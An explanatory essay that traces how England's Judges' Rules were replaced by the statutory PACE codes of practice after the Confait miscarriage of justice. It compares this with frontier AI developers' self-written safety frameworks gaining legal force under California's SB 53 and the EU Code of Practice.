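# How self-written safety rules become statutory codes: English policing and frontier AI

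## What are self-written safety rules, and what is a statutory code?

Self-written safety rules are those an organisation drafts for its own conduct and can change when it likes. A statutory code is a set of detailed rules that a public body issues under an Act that defines their legal effect. Rules that begin in an organisation's own handbook sometimes become part of a statutory code decades later.

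English policing went through roughly that change in the twentieth century. From 1912, officers questioned suspects under the Judges' Rules, a short set of guidelines from the senior judges of the King's Bench, and under their own forces' instructions. Neither had the force of law. After a wrongful conviction and two official inquiries, Parliament passed the *Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984* (PACE), which governs police powers and suspects' rights in England and Wales, and the government issued codes of practice under it.

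Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are at an earlier stage. They write their own documents about how they will handle dangerous models, and until recently only reputational pressure held them to those documents. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have now begun to give the documents legal effect. Each law has its own threshold for which companies it covers, usually based on some mix of revenue and the computing power used to train a model.

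### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) dates the practice to 2023 and counts 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Most of these frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that can act on their own for long stretches.

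The operative part of a framework is the if-then commitment, which requires a stated safeguard to be in place if a model reaches a stated capability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces a typical one from G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi. If a G42 model crosses the company's threshold for biological threats or offensive hacking, G42 must raise its safeguards to the second of four levels. At that level, as Bengio and colleagues summarise it, the company monitors use in real time, filters prompts and controls who has access. If G42 cannot reach the required level of protection for a released model, it must restrict the release. If it cannot reach the required level of security, it must pause work on making the model more capable.

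G42 imposed the "must" in those sentences on itself. It chose the threshold and can rewrite the document, so although such a framework is more precise than most corporate promises, on its own it is still a promise. Bengio and colleagues add that no standardised external audits of these frameworks exist, so outsiders have little way of checking whether a company has done what it wrote.

### Acts, codes and notes

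A rule about police conduct in England can appear in an Act, in a code under the Act, or in the notes that accompany the code, and its legal force depends on where it appears. The suspect's right to a solicitor, for example, appears in all three.

The right to consult a solicitor is in PACE itself, so only Parliament can take it away. Section 58, in Part V, entitles a person under arrest in a police station to consult a solicitor privately at any time, on request. Police may delay the consultation only on grounds that the section allows, and never beyond 36 hours.

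Code C, the PACE code on detention and questioning, sets out how the right to legal advice works in practice. The Home Office's *Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 (PACE) – Code C* (2023), in force from December 2023, requires police to tell detainees that free and independent legal advice is available and to display a poster about it in the charging area of every station. Officers should not do or say anything intended to discourage a detainee from getting advice. When a detainee asks for it, the custody officer, who is responsible for the people in the cells, must act without delay to get it. Section 58 contains none of these requirements, and its right to a solicitor "if he so requests" would be much less useful on its own to a suspect who did not know that he could ask.

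The notes for guidance are in the same booklet as the code. Note 3H concerns children and vulnerable adults, who have an "appropriate adult" (such as a parent or social worker) to support them at the station. It explains that they may not grasp the significance of what police tell them, and that they should always have the chance to see a solicitor without the appropriate adult present. But paragraph 1.3 of Code C excludes the notes from the code's provisions, so an officer who departs only from a note has not broken the code.

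Under section 67 of PACE, breaching a code does not by itself expose an officer to prosecution or a civil claim. But a court must take a provision of a code into account wherever it is relevant to a question the court has to decide. The court may then exclude evidence, which means refusing to let the prosecution use it because of how the police obtained it. The same section requires a minister to consult police representatives and the lawyers' professional bodies, among others, before issuing a code. Both Houses of Parliament must also approve the order that brings a new code into operation, though revisions can follow a simpler procedure.

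Other British codes and guidance vary in strength. *Democracy Denied?* (2021), a report by the House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee, distinguishes between official guidance that merely assists people, guidance they must by law "have regard to", and guidance they must obey. The committee took a duty to have regard to guidance to mean that people are expected to follow it unless they have cogent reasons not to. It therefore called statutory codes of this type "quasi-legislation" and wanted Parliament to scrutinise them. Under PACE, police officers must comply with the codes, while other people whose job is to investigate offences must have regard to them.

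### From promise to law

Between a company's private intentions and an Act of Parliament there are several intermediate positions, and much of the argument over AI regulation is about which of them to occupy. In rough order of legal force, they are:

1. Private policy. An organisation writes rules for its own staff. It can change or ignore them without anyone outside noticing.
2. Public pledge. The organisation publishes its rules, or promises in public to have some. Critics can now compare its conduct with its words, but a breach costs it only reputation. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI developers pledged in this way to publish safety frameworks.
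3. Duty to publish. A law obliges the organisation to have a document and to show it to the public. The organisation still decides most of what goes into it.
4. Duty to follow one's own text. A law penalises the organisation for departing from what it wrote. This gives the promise teeth, and it also gives the organisation a reason to promise less.
5. Code with officially settled content. A public process decides what the rules contain, and an Act gives them a legal effect.
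6. Direct statutory rule. The legislature writes the duty into the Act itself, as Parliament did with the right to a solicitor.

The four sets of rules that matter most here fit on this scale as follows:

- The Judges' Rules were closest to a public pledge, though judges wrote them and could reject a statement that police had taken in breach of them.
- The PACE codes are codes with officially settled content.
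- SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, combines a duty to publish with a duty to follow one's own text.
- The EU Code of Practice has officially settled content, but companies choose whether to sign it.

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Under the law, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, according to the bill's official digest, hosted by the news organisation CalMatters. The requirement to implement the framework takes the law beyond disclosure. The statute also creates civil penalties for violations, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI laws.

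A company may sign the EU's 2025 Code of Practice to show that it meets the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Bengio and colleagues count more than two dozen companies that had signed by December 2025.

So the scale combines two things that can vary separately: who decides what the rules contain, and whether anyone has to follow them. In California the law binds the company but lets it write the text, while in Europe outsiders write the text and companies choose whether to sign it. The Judges' Rules look more like the EU Code of Practice than like any company's framework, since outsiders wrote them and they did not bind directly. Both have had firmer legal backing, though, with trial judges able to reject a statement under the Judges' Rules and the AI Act supporting the EU code.

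American legislators have so far kept to the middle of the scale. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared nine state bills, international texts and industry proposals up to June 2026. All nine have the developer write a safety framework, publish it in some form, assess risks and reduce them. The most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. None of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan contains that requirement.

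### Enforced self-regulation

In 1982 the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed "enforced self-regulation", in which a company writes its own rules and a public body approves and enforces them. This falls between a duty to follow one's own text and a code whose content is officially settled.

Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, began by observing that companies often inspect themselves better than the state can. At one Australian drug plant he visited, the American parent company sent about three inspectors on unannounced visits twice a year, each lasting more than a week. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew when to expect the visit. One plant is weak evidence about industry as a whole, but his reasons are general. Company inspectors know the products, can ask anyone anything, and have a fair idea where to look for a cover-up.

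He wrote that companies may be more capable than governments of regulating their business, but are "not necessarily more willing". In his view, a voluntary programme will stop violations that cost the company money, and some that cost it nothing, but managers will commonly ignore advice to comply when compliance is expensive and benefits someone else.

Braithwaite proposed to keep the company's knowledge but take away its discretion. The government would compel each company to write rules suited to the company's circumstances. An agency would hear from citizens' groups and anyone else with an interest, then approve the rules or send them back as too weak. The company would pay for its own independent inspection unit, and government inspectors would spend their time checking that the unit was independent and tough. Breaking the approved rules would be against the law. If managers overruled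 the unit, its director would have to tell the agency or face criminal liability.

SB 53 has part of this design. The company writes its own rules and the state can penalise it for breaking those rules, but no agency has to approve a framework before it takes effect. A developer can therefore comply fully with a weak framework, which Braithwaite's approval stage was meant to prevent.

### Why compare AI companies with the police?

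Braithwaite's distinction between being able and being willing is also the best reason to look at the police. Detectives knew far more about questioning suspects than the judges and ministers who supervised them, and they had strong reasons to want confessions. For decades they worked under rules they could break with little consequence. *The justice lottery?* (Pleasence, Kemp and Balmer, 2011) cites earlier research which found that the Judges' Rules left police "considerable discretion" to keep a suspect from a solicitor. In the pre-PACE studies it collects, fewer than one detainee in ten asked for legal advice. Frontier developers resemble the detectives in two ways. They understand their models better than any regulator does, and they make money by releasing them.

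The comparison is imperfect because judges, not the police, wrote the Judges' Rules, at the Home Secretary's request. Police forces wrote only their own internal instructions, which are closer to a company's safety framework. The Judges' Rules are better evidence of how a powerful body behaves under respectable rules that lack the force of law than of how it behaves under rules it wrote itself.

Legislation also came much faster in AI than in policing. PACE came into force on 1 January 1986 (Clark, 2005, *The Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984*), 74 years after the first Judges' Rules. AI companies went from their first published frameworks to a binding state law in under three years, although that law leaves most of the content to them.

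| Date | English policing |
|---|---|
| 1912 | Judges issue the first Judges' Rules |
| 1964 | The judges reissue the Rules |
| 1972 | A court convicts three youths over the killing of Maxwell Confait in London |
| 1977 | Sir Henry Fisher's inquiry into the case reports breaches of the Judges' Rules |
| 1981 | The Royal Commission on Criminal Procedure reports |
| October 1984 | PACE receives royal assent |
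| January 1986 | PACE comes into force, and Code C replaces the Judges' Rules |
| April 1991 | A revised Code C strengthens the duty to tell detainees about free legal advice |

| Date | Frontier AI |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Frontier developers begin to publish safety frameworks |
| May 2024 | Sixteen developers sign the Seoul pledge |
| June 2024 | The EU enacts the AI Act |
| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047 |
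| 2025 | The EU Code of Practice appears |
| September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act |
| January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |
| By June 2026 | Illinois approves its own frontier AI bill, SB 315 |

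## Why did Parliament replace the Judges' Rules?

By the early 1980s both the police and their critics had reasons to want the Judges' Rules gone. The Rules gave suspects little protection, and officers often could not tell whether they were breaking them. But both faults were old, and Parliament had left the Rules alone for seven decades, through at least one scandal worse than the one that finally prompted it to act. Most of the explanation must therefore lie in what was different in the 1970s.

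### What the Rules required

Victorian judges hardly expected the police to question prisoners. In 1882 Lord Brampton, a judge, advised constables to watch and listen but say nothing. According to the Royal Commission on Criminal Procedure's *Report* (1981), most forces still followed that advice in 1929.

Judges disagreed, however, about what an officer should do when a suspect did talk. In 1906 the Chief Constable of Birmingham wrote to the Lord Chief Justice for help, because one judge had criticised an officer for cautioning a suspect (warning him that he need not speak) and another had criticised an officer for not doing so. Practice varied between police forces. The Home Secretary asked the judges to explain how police could question people without courts rejecting the evidence. The judges responded with four rules in 1912 and had added five more by 1918.

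The Rules were advice about what a court would accept, written for officers who asked few questions. By the 1970s, questioning had become a bigger part of police work, and about a quarter of all detections came from questioning people the police had arrested for a different offence.

The judges rewrote the Rules in 1964. A committee of judges did the drafting and a meeting of all the Queen's Bench judges approved the result, according to a minister's account in Hansard (1975), the official record of Parliament. The Home Office circulated them with its own Administrative Directions to the police. Between them, the two documents contained these main provisions:

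- An officer could question anyone, suspect or not, who might have useful information. Nobody had to answer.
- Once an officer had evidence that gave reasonable grounds for suspicion, he had to caution the suspect: "You are not obliged to say anything unless you wish to do so". The caution went on to warn that police might write down whatever the suspect said and use it in evidence.
- When police had enough evidence to charge someone, they had to charge him, caution him again and, except in unusual circumstances, stop asking about that offence.
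- A suspect could consult a solicitor privately at any stage, even in custody, provided that this caused no "unreasonable delay or hindrance" to the investigation.
- Police should interview a child only with a parent, guardian or other adult from outside the police present, "as far as practicable".
- A confession had to be voluntary, meaning that nobody in authority had obtained it by threats, promises or oppression.

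The provisos about solicitors and children left the police to decide when the protection applied.

### What happened after a breach

The law itself required confessions to be voluntary, and a judge had to exclude any that were not. The rest of the Rules had much weaker standing, as the appeal judges made clear in 1918 in *Rex v Voisin*. Police had found part of a woman's body in a parcel, with a handwritten note that read "Bladie Belgiam". They asked their suspect, without cautioning him, to write "Bloody Belgian", and he made the same spelling mistakes. The trial judge let the jury see the handwriting, and the appeal failed.

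The court held that the Rules "have not the force of law". They were administrative directions, which police authorities should enforce on their own officers. If police took a statement contrary to the spirit of the Rules, the trial judge could reject it or let the jury hear it. Australian courts adopted the same arrangement. According to the Australian Law Reform Commission's *The Law relating to Interrogation and Confessions*, the judge in practice asks whether using the confession would be unfair to the accused, and considers a breach of the Rules as one factor.

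So a detective who broke the Rules took only a small risk. Most defendants pleaded guilty, so no judge examined how the police had obtained the confession. English judges also disliked using the law of evidence to control the police. In *R v Sang* (1979), Lord Diplock said that disciplining the police was not part of a judge's function, and that breaches of their rules of conduct were a matter for the police disciplinary authorities. In effect the courts had left enforcement to the police, as they had in *Voisin*.

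Conscientious officers complained instead that nobody could say in advance what counted as a voluntary confession. Judges had seen nothing wrong when a mother told her small son and his friend that they "had better, as good boys, tell the truth", but had objected when a father told his son, in front of a policeman, to put his cards on the table. Whether questioning was "oppressive" depended partly on how tough and experienced the suspect was. The Royal Commission on Criminal Procedure pointed out that an officer had to guess at this during an investigation, and that a judge might decide months later that the guess was wrong.

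### How far the police complied

Until the late 1970s, researchers had done little work on what happened in interview rooms. The Royal Commission, which sat from 1978 to 1981, paid for a series of studies and collected others. In these studies, officers followed some of the rules fairly well. They gave the caution readily. They generally found an adult to sit with a child, and when they didn't, it was partly because parents were unavailable or refused to come, as were a third of the parents of 50 juveniles in one study by Paul Softley. Parliament had given suspects the right in 1977 to have a relative or friend told of their arrest, and officers rarely refused this.

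The police often refused suspects' requests for a solicitor. Softley found that about one suspect in ten asked for one, and that the police turned down a third of those requests. Defendants' own accounts put the refusal rate much higher. In a sample of defendants who had pleaded not guilty at Birmingham Crown Court, a third said they had asked for a solicitor, and more than three-quarters of those said the police had refused. In a study of convicted prisoners by Michael Zander, a law professor, somewhat less than half said they had asked, and three-quarters of those reported a refusal. Defendants and prisoners have reasons to blame the police, and the Commission treated their figures with caution.

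Many suspects did not know they could ask for a solicitor. Most forces only put up a notice in the charge office and the cells. In one force that Softley studied, one suspect in five asked for a solicitor, compared with one in fifteen elsewhere. The Commission suggested that handing suspects a notice, or reading it to them, might explain such a difference.

Officers, then, kept to the formalities that hindered them little and were much less reliable about the one most likely to lose them a confession. Braithwaite had made a similar point about company managers and voluntary compliance. The police followed the rule on cautioning most consistently, but it may have been the least effective at protecting suspects. Only 4 per cent of the suspects Softley observed refused to answer every substantive question, and six in ten confessed or made an admission. The Commission's psychological research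 suggested that few people can stay silent under the pressure of custody, whatever an officer has told them about their rights.

### Three confessions in Catford

At 1.21 am on 22 April 1972 the London Fire Brigade answered a call to a house in Doggett Road, Catford, south London, where a fireman found the body of Maxwell Confait, a 26-year-old sex worker. Confait had been strangled. Two days later police arrested three youths, and within hours all three appeared to have confessed (Gillman, 1981, *Beyond reasonable doubt?*). Colin Lattimore was 18 and had a mental age of eight, Ronald Leighton was 15, and Ahmet Salih was 14.

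The youths had no solicitor and had signed their statements by two in the morning, according to The Justice Gap's *Cases the changed us*, a magazine account of the case. The prosecution relied mainly on those statements because the medical evidence conflicted with its case. Two doctors had first estimated that Confait died between 8 pm and 10 pm, when the youths had alibis. Neither doctor had taken the body's rectal temperature, which *A Murder in Catford* (2015), a chapter in a history of the common law, describes as the most accurate way to estimate the time of death. At the trial, the doctors seemed to accept that Confait could have died as late as 1 am, close to the time of the fire and to when the prosecution said he was killed.

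In November 1972 an Old Bailey jury convicted Leighton of murder, Lattimore of manslaughter on grounds of diminished responsibility, and all three of arson. Leighton went to prison indefinitely, Lattimore to Rampton secure hospital, and Salih to an approved school for four years. The courts refused them leave to appeal.

While campaigning in 1974, Christopher Price, the Labour candidate in Lewisham, called on Lattimore's mother, who told him he could have her vote if he got her son out of jail. He won the seat and pressed the Home Office about the case for more than a year. By June 1975 the Home Secretary, Roy Jenkins, had referred the convictions to the Court of Appeal (Hansard, 1975). That October the court, led by Lord Justice Scarman, accepted that Confait had died by midnight and quashed all the convictions.

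The government at first defended the Rules. In a Commons debate the following month, Price complained that a trial court had accepted a confession from someone with an IQ of 68, and that the Administrative Directions covered many kinds of vulnerable suspect but not the mentally handicapped. Another MP, Ivan Lawrence, thought that the police often broke the Rules and that judges did not properly enforce them. According to Hansard, the Home Office minister, Shirley Summerskill, replied that the Rules had "stood the test of time pretty well" and that the courts already had full power to exclude improperly obtained confessions. The courts did have that power, but the judge in the Confait trial had heard argument about the confessions and admitted them.

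### What Fisher found, and what he got wrong

Jenkins and the Attorney-General had by then asked Sir Henry Fisher, a former High Court judge, to examine how the three had come to trial. Fisher sat in private, and his remit stopped where the trial began, so he could not examine the barristers' and judge's conduct in court. His report appeared in December 1977. The Home Secretary's summary in Hansard (1977) lists several criticisms of the police, including specific breaches of the Judges' Rules and interviews with the youths without their parents present. Fisher also faulted the pathologist, the office of the Director of Public Prosecutions and prosecuting counsel. He rejected the youths' claim that officers had assaulted them.

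The evidence that people bound by the Rules did not know them was perhaps more damaging. The clearest example was Administrative Direction 7, which allowed a suspect to telephone a solicitor or friends. A question to the Home Secretary in Hansard (1978) quotes Fisher's view that, under the existing system, it could become "a dead letter". In an April debate in Hansard (1978), Price said the report's most shattering finding was that nobody, including the police, eminent barristers and judges, understood what the Rules meant. One practical cause, he said, was that *Archbold*, the handbook judges used to look up points of criminal procedure, omitted many of the Home Office circulars that supplemented the Rules.

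Price was a campaigner and put the point strongly, but the government's response suggests that he was close to right. It agreed to reissue the Rules, the Directions and the circulars in one document so that police and lawyers would know them. According to a written answer in Hansard (1978), the government reissued the Rules and Directions on 23 June, and the Home Secretary planned no further guidance until the Royal Commission had reported. The government was less forthcoming about the Metropolitan Police's general orders, the instructions the force wrote for its own officers. Fisher's report cited them often, and Price said he had repeatedly asked for them to be published. Summerskill answered that the force had long kept them private because they included operational information.

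Fisher, a former judge, was badly wrong about the crime itself. He concluded that, on the balance of probabilities, all three youths had taken part in the arson and that Leighton and Salih had been involved in the killing, although the Court of Appeal had cleared both. Price said in the Commons that Fisher had made psychological judgments for which his sheltered background had not equipped him.

The truth came out by chance early in 1980 when, Gillman reports, a prison governor passed on word that someone was blackmailing an inmate over an old murder. Two Scotland Yard detectives persuaded the inmate to talk. He said that he had visited Confait with a friend, and that one of them had strangled Confait with a scarf and later returned to set fire to the house. The detectives traced the friend, who confirmed the story. That August the Attorney-General told Parliament that Confait had died before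 midday on 21 April, many hours earlier than anyone had argued at the trial (Hansard, 1980). He said that Fisher would not have held any of the three responsible if he had had the new evidence. There was not enough evidence to prosecute anyone else. The Home Office paid the three a total of £65,000 in 1981.

Fisher's mistake seems to have done little harm to the case for reform. For most of the Royal Commission's inquiry, the latest official findings were that two of the three had probably helped to kill Confait. But Fisher had also found breaches of the Rules, and because he believed that the police had largely caught the right people, his criticisms would have been hard to dismiss as sympathy for the accused.

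### The Royal Commission

Fisher accepted that one case was too narrow a basis for fundamental changes in the law. According to Price, the Home Office had Fisher's report privately by March 1977, with a recommendation for a Royal Commission. The Prime Minister, James Callaghan, announced one on 23 June.

*A Murder in Catford* presents the Confait case as the case that led to PACE. In explaining its own origins, the Royal Commission on Criminal Procedure mentioned the Confait case, but also rising crime, complaints that criminal procedure hampered the police, and doubts about letting the people who investigated a crime decide whether to prosecute. Zander, cited by The Justice Gap, thought that the treatment of suspects in police stations had become "a running sore" by 1972, the year Confait was killed.

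Earlier official bodies had avoided the subject of police questioning or failed to change the rules on it. The government advised the Royal Commission on the Police, which reported in 1962, to leave interrogation to the judges. Ten years later the Criminal Law Revision Committee, a group of lawyers advising the government, proposed letting juries hold a suspect's silence under questioning against him. Many lawyers and politicians saw this as an attack on the right of silence. Others, including a minority of the committee, would have accepted the change if the law also made the police tape-record interviews. Together the two groups were enough to stop the proposal, and the government dropped the whole report. After that, ministers had reason to doubt that they could give the police more power without also giving suspects more protection.

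The new commission had sixteen members under Sir Cyril Philips, a historian. They included an appeal judge, a former chief constable and the trade union leader Jack Jones. Members visited every police area in England and Wales and travelled abroad, and the commission cost nearly £1.2 million.

The argument over tape recording shows what the Commission's research achieved. Price had been pressing for a trial of recording since 1975, and the Home Office had spent years on a committee and then a consultation. Police officers had told him that a suspect could spoil a recording by shouting at an imaginary attacker to stop hitting him. Commissioners asked police in the United States and Sweden, who already used recorders, and nobody could recall a suspect trying this. The Commission also ran its own experiment. It estimated that recording and transcribing interviews for the more serious offences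 would cost £6.5 million a year, while recording only an officer's closing summary and any written statement would cost about £800,000. It recommended the cheaper option and wanted the police to start at once.

The Commission recommended that Parliament replace the Judges' Rules by setting out all the rules on the treatment of suspects in statute. Interviews would be governed by a code of practice made by the Home Secretary and approved by Parliament. The Commission listed the subjects for the code and left the wording to others. It did not recommend what Price most wanted, the automatic exclusion of any evidence that police obtained in breach of the rules. All but one of the members opposed that as a general remedy, partly because it could help only the small minority of suspects who contested their cases in court.

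### The bargain

Parliament gave the police some powers and suspects some safeguards, although the Commission had been wary of a simple trade between the two. Such a trade relied on the assumptions that the right answer lay somewhere in the middle and that both sides knew how the system worked in practice, and both assumptions looked doubtful.

The police wanted wider powers and, almost as much, clearer ones. Some large city forces could stop and search people for stolen goods under an 1839 law, but many other forces had no such power. The law on how long police could hold someone without charge was unclear. The 1984 Act dealt with both problems and attached conditions to each new or clearer power.

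| Subject | What the police gained | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and search | A power for every force to search people and vehicles for stolen goods, weapons and burglary tools | A need for reasonable suspicion, and duties to give reasons and make a record |
| Arrest | A power to arrest for any offence, however minor, where a summons would not work | A duty to tell the person the grounds for the arrest |
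| Detention and questioning | An express power to hold a suspect in order to question him, for up to 96 hours in serious cases | A custody officer outside the investigation, regular reviews, magistrates' approval beyond 36 hours, a right to a solicitor, and tape recording |
| Searching premises | Warrants to look for evidence of serious offences, even in the homes of people not under suspicion | Extra obstacles to seizing confidential material such as medical records |

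The police did not get everything they wanted. They had asked the Royal Commission to let courts draw conclusions from a suspect's silence, but a majority of its members refused, and Parliament did not allow a version of this until 1994. The 96-hour detention limit gave the police more time than many lawyers thought tolerable, but it was also the first firm limit on them.

Parliament passed the package on the second attempt. William Whitelaw, the Conservative Home Secretary, introduced a Police and Criminal Evidence Bill in November 1982. Doctors, clergy and journalists objected to the powers it would give police to search for confidential records. The bill had not passed when the Prime Minister, Margaret Thatcher, called an election for June 1983, so it lapsed. Her government was re-elected with a majority of 144, and Whitelaw's successor, Leon Brittan, introduced a revised bill that autumn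 with more protection for confidential material. It received royal assent on 31 October 1984.

### Other pressures

Mistaken identifications gave another reason, besides the Confait case, to distrust the old arrangements. In 1976 a committee under Lord Devlin reported on two men whom courts had convicted because witnesses wrongly identified them. The committee recommended legislation, but the Court of Appeal acted first, issuing guidelines that required judges to warn juries about the dangers of identification evidence. Judges could fix much of this problem themselves because it arose in the courtroom, but they had much less control over what happened in police stations.

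Corruption also weakened the argument that the public could trust the police to enforce their own rules, even though taking bribes was a different kind of wrongdoing from conducting a careless interview. In 1977 courts jailed senior London detectives who had taken bribes from pornographers.

In April 1981, three months after the Royal Commission reported, rioting broke out in Brixton, south London, following a police operation in which officers stopped more than 900 people within days. Lord Scarman, who had presided over the Confait appeal, led the inquiry. His report made stop and search an urgent political question. He also called for the police to consult local communities and for a more independent complaints system, and PACE adopted both ideas. Parliament might well have passed an Act without the riots, because ministers already had the Commission's proposals, but ministers would have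 had less reason to hurry.

### Why earlier scandals changed so little

Scandal alone does not explain why Parliament replaced the Judges' Rules, which had remained in use after earlier English scandals about police evidence. Scandals do help bring about reform, as Price suggested when he told the Commons in 1978 that it was "a very English tradition that we reform anything only after a particular scandal".

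The worst case was that of Timothy Evans, who confessed to the police and was hanged in 1950 for murdering his baby daughter. Three years later, John Christie, who lived in the same house and had been the chief prosecution witness, was found to be a serial killer. An inquiry in 1953 nevertheless upheld Evans's guilt. A second, in 1966, decided that he had probably killed his wife but not his daughter, and he received a posthumous pardon. His case had already helped campaigners persuade Parliament to suspend hanging in 1965, but that reform did not change how police questioned suspects in stations.

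Harold Challenor, a London detective sergeant, planted pieces of brick on demonstrators in 1963 so he could charge them with carrying weapons. Three junior officers went to prison. Challenor was too mentally ill to stand trial, and the inquiry that followed spent much of its effort on how he had remained on duty in that state. Planting evidence was already a crime, so the affair looked like a failure of one man and his supervisors. It gave no obvious reason to rewrite the rules on questioning, which the judges were already revising.

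The Confait case had no obvious villains, as Price himself said, and Fisher cleared the officers of assault. This made it a better argument for new rules than the Challenor case, because ordinary officers following normal practice had obtained three false confessions.

Two even more famous miscarriages of justice were overturned too late to explain why Parliament passed PACE, though accounts of the Act's origins often cite them. The Guildford Four and the Birmingham Six went to prison in 1975 for IRA bombings, largely on the strength of confessions obtained under the old system. The Court of Appeal freed the Guildford Four in 1989 and the Birmingham Six in 1991 (Covert History, *Birmingham Six*, 2025), when PACE had already been in force for years. Their release drove a later round of reform, including a new Royal Commission and an independent body to review suspect convictions.

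### Five conditions for reform

No minister or inquiry set out what it took to replace the Judges' Rules. The following list is an inference from the events, and one country's experience cannot prove that every item was necessary.

1. There were named victims with someone to speak for them. Complaints about interrogation were old and general. Lattimore, Leighton and Salih gave them faces, and Price had a seat in Parliament from which to keep asking questions.
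2. An authoritative person found that officers had broken the rules and that the system had let it pass. Fisher did this in 1977. The Evans inquiries had argued about who killed whom, and the Challenor inquiry about one officer's health.
3. An independent body worked out a replacement. Fisher could say what had gone wrong in one investigation, but the Royal Commission had the staff, the research and the mixed membership to propose a whole system. A Labour government appointed it and a Conservative one acted on its report.
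4. The people who would have to obey the new rules got something in return. The police had lived comfortably enough with the Judges' Rules, and they had more to gain from a law that also settled their powers.
5. The government had parliamentary time and the votes to use it. In the spring of 1983 the other conditions were all in place, and the bill still died.

Of these explanations, the evidence is strongest for the bargain and for parliamentary time. The Criminal Law Revision Committee had tried and failed to give the police what they wanted without a matching safeguard, and the lost bill supports the explanation based on parliamentary time. The evidence is weaker for the role of the victims. Pressure for change was building before Confait died, and the Royal Commission did much of its work while two of the three youths were still under Fisher's suspicion. This suggests that the reform depended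 less on their innocence than on the proof that officers had broken the Rules.

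## How were the police codes of practice drafted?

The Home Office wrote the codes of practice and spent more than three years on parts of them. Parliament set the outline in PACE and could accept or reject the finished codes, but could not amend them.

### Sorting the rules

The Royal Commission on Criminal Procedure thought that rules affecting a person's liberty or privacy belonged in an Act. Those rules covered arrest, detention, searches and surveillance. It thought the rules on treating and questioning a suspect already in custody could go into subordinate legislation, which a minister makes under an Act. The Home Secretary could then adjust the details in light of experience, without waiting for a new Act.

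PACE follows this scheme closely. Powers, time limits and core rights are in the Act, and procedure is in the codes. The notes for guidance contain advice on applying the codes, including a good deal about tact and judgment that would be hard to word as an order.

When the bill entered Parliament, it did not provide for a code on stop and search. The government added this provision at a late stage in the Lords. Giles Shaw, a Home Office minister, told the Commons in October 1984 that the police wanted such a code and that this had impressed ministers (Hansard, 1984). Officers who search people on "reasonable suspicion" have reason to want guidance beforehand on what counts as reasonable.

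The Commission considered listing forbidden interrogation tactics in a code but decided against it, except for a ban on violence, threats and inhuman or degrading treatment. A ban on bluffing would be hard to define, because it might cover only outright lies about the evidence, or also keeping quiet about some of it, even by accident. A ban on offering bail in return for a confession would achieve little, because suspects often assume that confessing will get them home sooner.

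The Commission preferred "rules whose breach can be clearly demonstrated", both at the time and afterwards. It suggested meal breaks after set periods, a limit on the number of officers in the room, no questioning of people who were substantially drunk or drugged, and standards for lighting and seating. This was a sensible choice, but a detective could keep every one of those rules and still trick a suspect into a false confession. The Commission relied on better training, checks on the details of confessions, and juries and magistrates to guard against this.

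### How a minister makes a code

Section 66 requires the Home Secretary to issue codes on stop and search, searches of premises, seizure of property, and the detention, treatment, questioning and identification of suspects. Section 60 separately requires a code on tape recording.

Section 67 sets out the procedure. The original version, still in the *Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984* in 2000, had four steps:

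1. The Home Secretary published a draft code.
2. Anyone could comment, and the Home Secretary had to consider the comments and could change the draft.
3. The Home Secretary laid the draft before both Houses of Parliament.
4. The Home Secretary made an order to bring the code into operation, which had no effect until each House approved it.

The first four codes went through this process in 1985. The Home Office published them for comment in January. Police, lawyers, civil liberties organisations and community groups replied, sometimes asking for opposite things. The Home Office laid the order before Parliament on 30 October. The Commons agreed to it in early December without a vote, and the Lords debated it on 9 December, about three weeks before the codes took effect.

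By then, more than a year had passed since the Act became law. *Keeping pace?* (Hardcastle, Paul and Cape, 2026) explains that the government delayed bringing most of it into force because it expected a large effect on the work of lawyers, police and courts. Some forces used the time for trial runs. Lord Glenarthur, the minister who presented the codes to the Lords, said officers in those forces had found them easier to work with than they had feared (Hansard, 1985). But Gerald Bermingham, an MP, told the Commons that officers in the London trials seemed to have broken the codes more often than they kept them (Hansard, 1985). Both accounts could be true, since officers can find a rule manageable and still ignore it.

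Parliament has since changed the procedure in ways that mostly make life easier for the minister. The current section 67, in the *Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984* as amended, differs from the original in four main respects:

- **Consultation.** Since January 2004 the section has listed the bodies that the minister must consult, and it no longer requires a published draft. In practice the Home Office still publishes drafts.
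- **Approval.** A new code still needs a vote in each House. For a revision, the minister can make the order without a vote, provided that he lays it before Parliament.
- **Scope.** A code can apply only in certain areas, for a certain period or to certain offences, so the Home Office can try out a rule before applying it everywhere.
- **Forced changes.** Since 2017 the minister has been able to skip consultation when new legislation makes a revision necessary and leaves no choice about its content. The minister must publish a statement to that effect.

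The list of consultees includes representatives of police and crime commissioners, chief constables, barristers, solicitors and legal executives, and anyone else the minister thinks fit. The Royal Commission had wanted the Home Secretary to consult judges and experts in medicine and psychology, but none of them is on the list. The lawyers are the only group on it who are there to speak for suspects.

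### Objections in Parliament

Peers had worried throughout the Act's passage that codes would carry less weight than a statute. Lord Elwyn-Jones, a former Lord Chancellor, raised this concern again in the December debate. He quoted a Brunel University academic who saw in the codes an unhealthy trend towards "rules of indeterminate status" and thought much of their content could have gone into the Act. He also pointed out that the House had only this debate in which to examine the codes and could not amend them.

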